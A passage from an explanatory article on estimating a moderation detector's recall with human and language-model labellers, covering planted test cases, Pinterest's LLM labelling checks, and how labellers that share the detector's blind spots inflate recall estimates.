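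People are less reliable at spotting rare cases. Someone who has read thousands of benign items comes to expect another and may overlook a case that would have been obvious in a more varied set. The operator can measure how often the labeller recognises cases by hiding known ones in the queue. If the labeller recognises 180 of 200, the estimate of r is 90%, with a 95% interval from 85% to 93%. But adding 200 cases to the sample of 30,000 raises their frequency from one in 4,950 to about one in 147, which may keep the labeller more alert than usual. Planting fewer cases would be more realistic but would make the measurement less precise.

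### Language models as labellers

Labelling with language models avoids the problem of reviewer boredom and is cheap enough to make large samples practical. Pinterest reports that using a model cut the cost of its measurements by more than 90% and the time they took by a factor of about 15. Before using a model for a policy area, the company compares the model's labels with the majority verdict of three people. It then keeps sending people a random subsample drawn with the same weights as the main sample. Using the same weights matters because error rates on a convenient set of examples may not hold for the items that dominate the estimate.

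On Pinterest's expert-checked test sets, the labeller's F1 score was within about 0.5% of human reviewers'. Recall differed by more than ten percentage points between models, so the company repeats the tests whenever it changes the model. These tests are a good safeguard against a labeller that is unreliable in general, but a weaker one against a labeller that fails on the same cases as the detector, especially if the test set contains few of those cases.

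A labeller that shares the detector's blind spots will confirm the detector's mistakes. The risk is most obvious when the same model does both jobs. Pinterest reduces it by keeping its labeller separate from the models that enforce its rules. Models built separately can still learn the same mistakes from similar data.

A majority vote among several models helps less than one would expect from the number of votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives an example of ten models, eight of which choose the same answer. Three of the eight share a blind spot, so their votes count for less than three independent ones. The study also finds that greater accuracy does not necessarily make models' errors more independent. Suppose three labellers each miss 10% of cases. If their errors were independent, all three would miss only one case in 1,000, but if none of them can detect an attack family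 that makes up 8% of cases, they will all miss at least 80 in 1,000.

Using a different kind of model may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares how language models and specialised decision models grade work against a list of criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when set to put more effort into the task. The study can't show whether the cause was similar training, overly literal reading or unwritten conventions. Some disagreements with human raters may also have been the raters' errors.

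An operator should therefore measure the labeller's recall on cases that the detector missed, rather than on cases in general. Suppose a labeller recognises 97.5% of the 800 cases that the detector caught, but only 60% of the 200 it missed. The labeller's overall recall is 90%. It would find 120 of the missed cases among the cleared items, and an operator who corrected for 90% recall would estimate that there were 133. The detector's estimated recall would then be 86% instead of the true 80%, even with no sampling error and no false marks. The detector's earlier misses are a good test set for the labeller if people, rather than another model, confirmed them.
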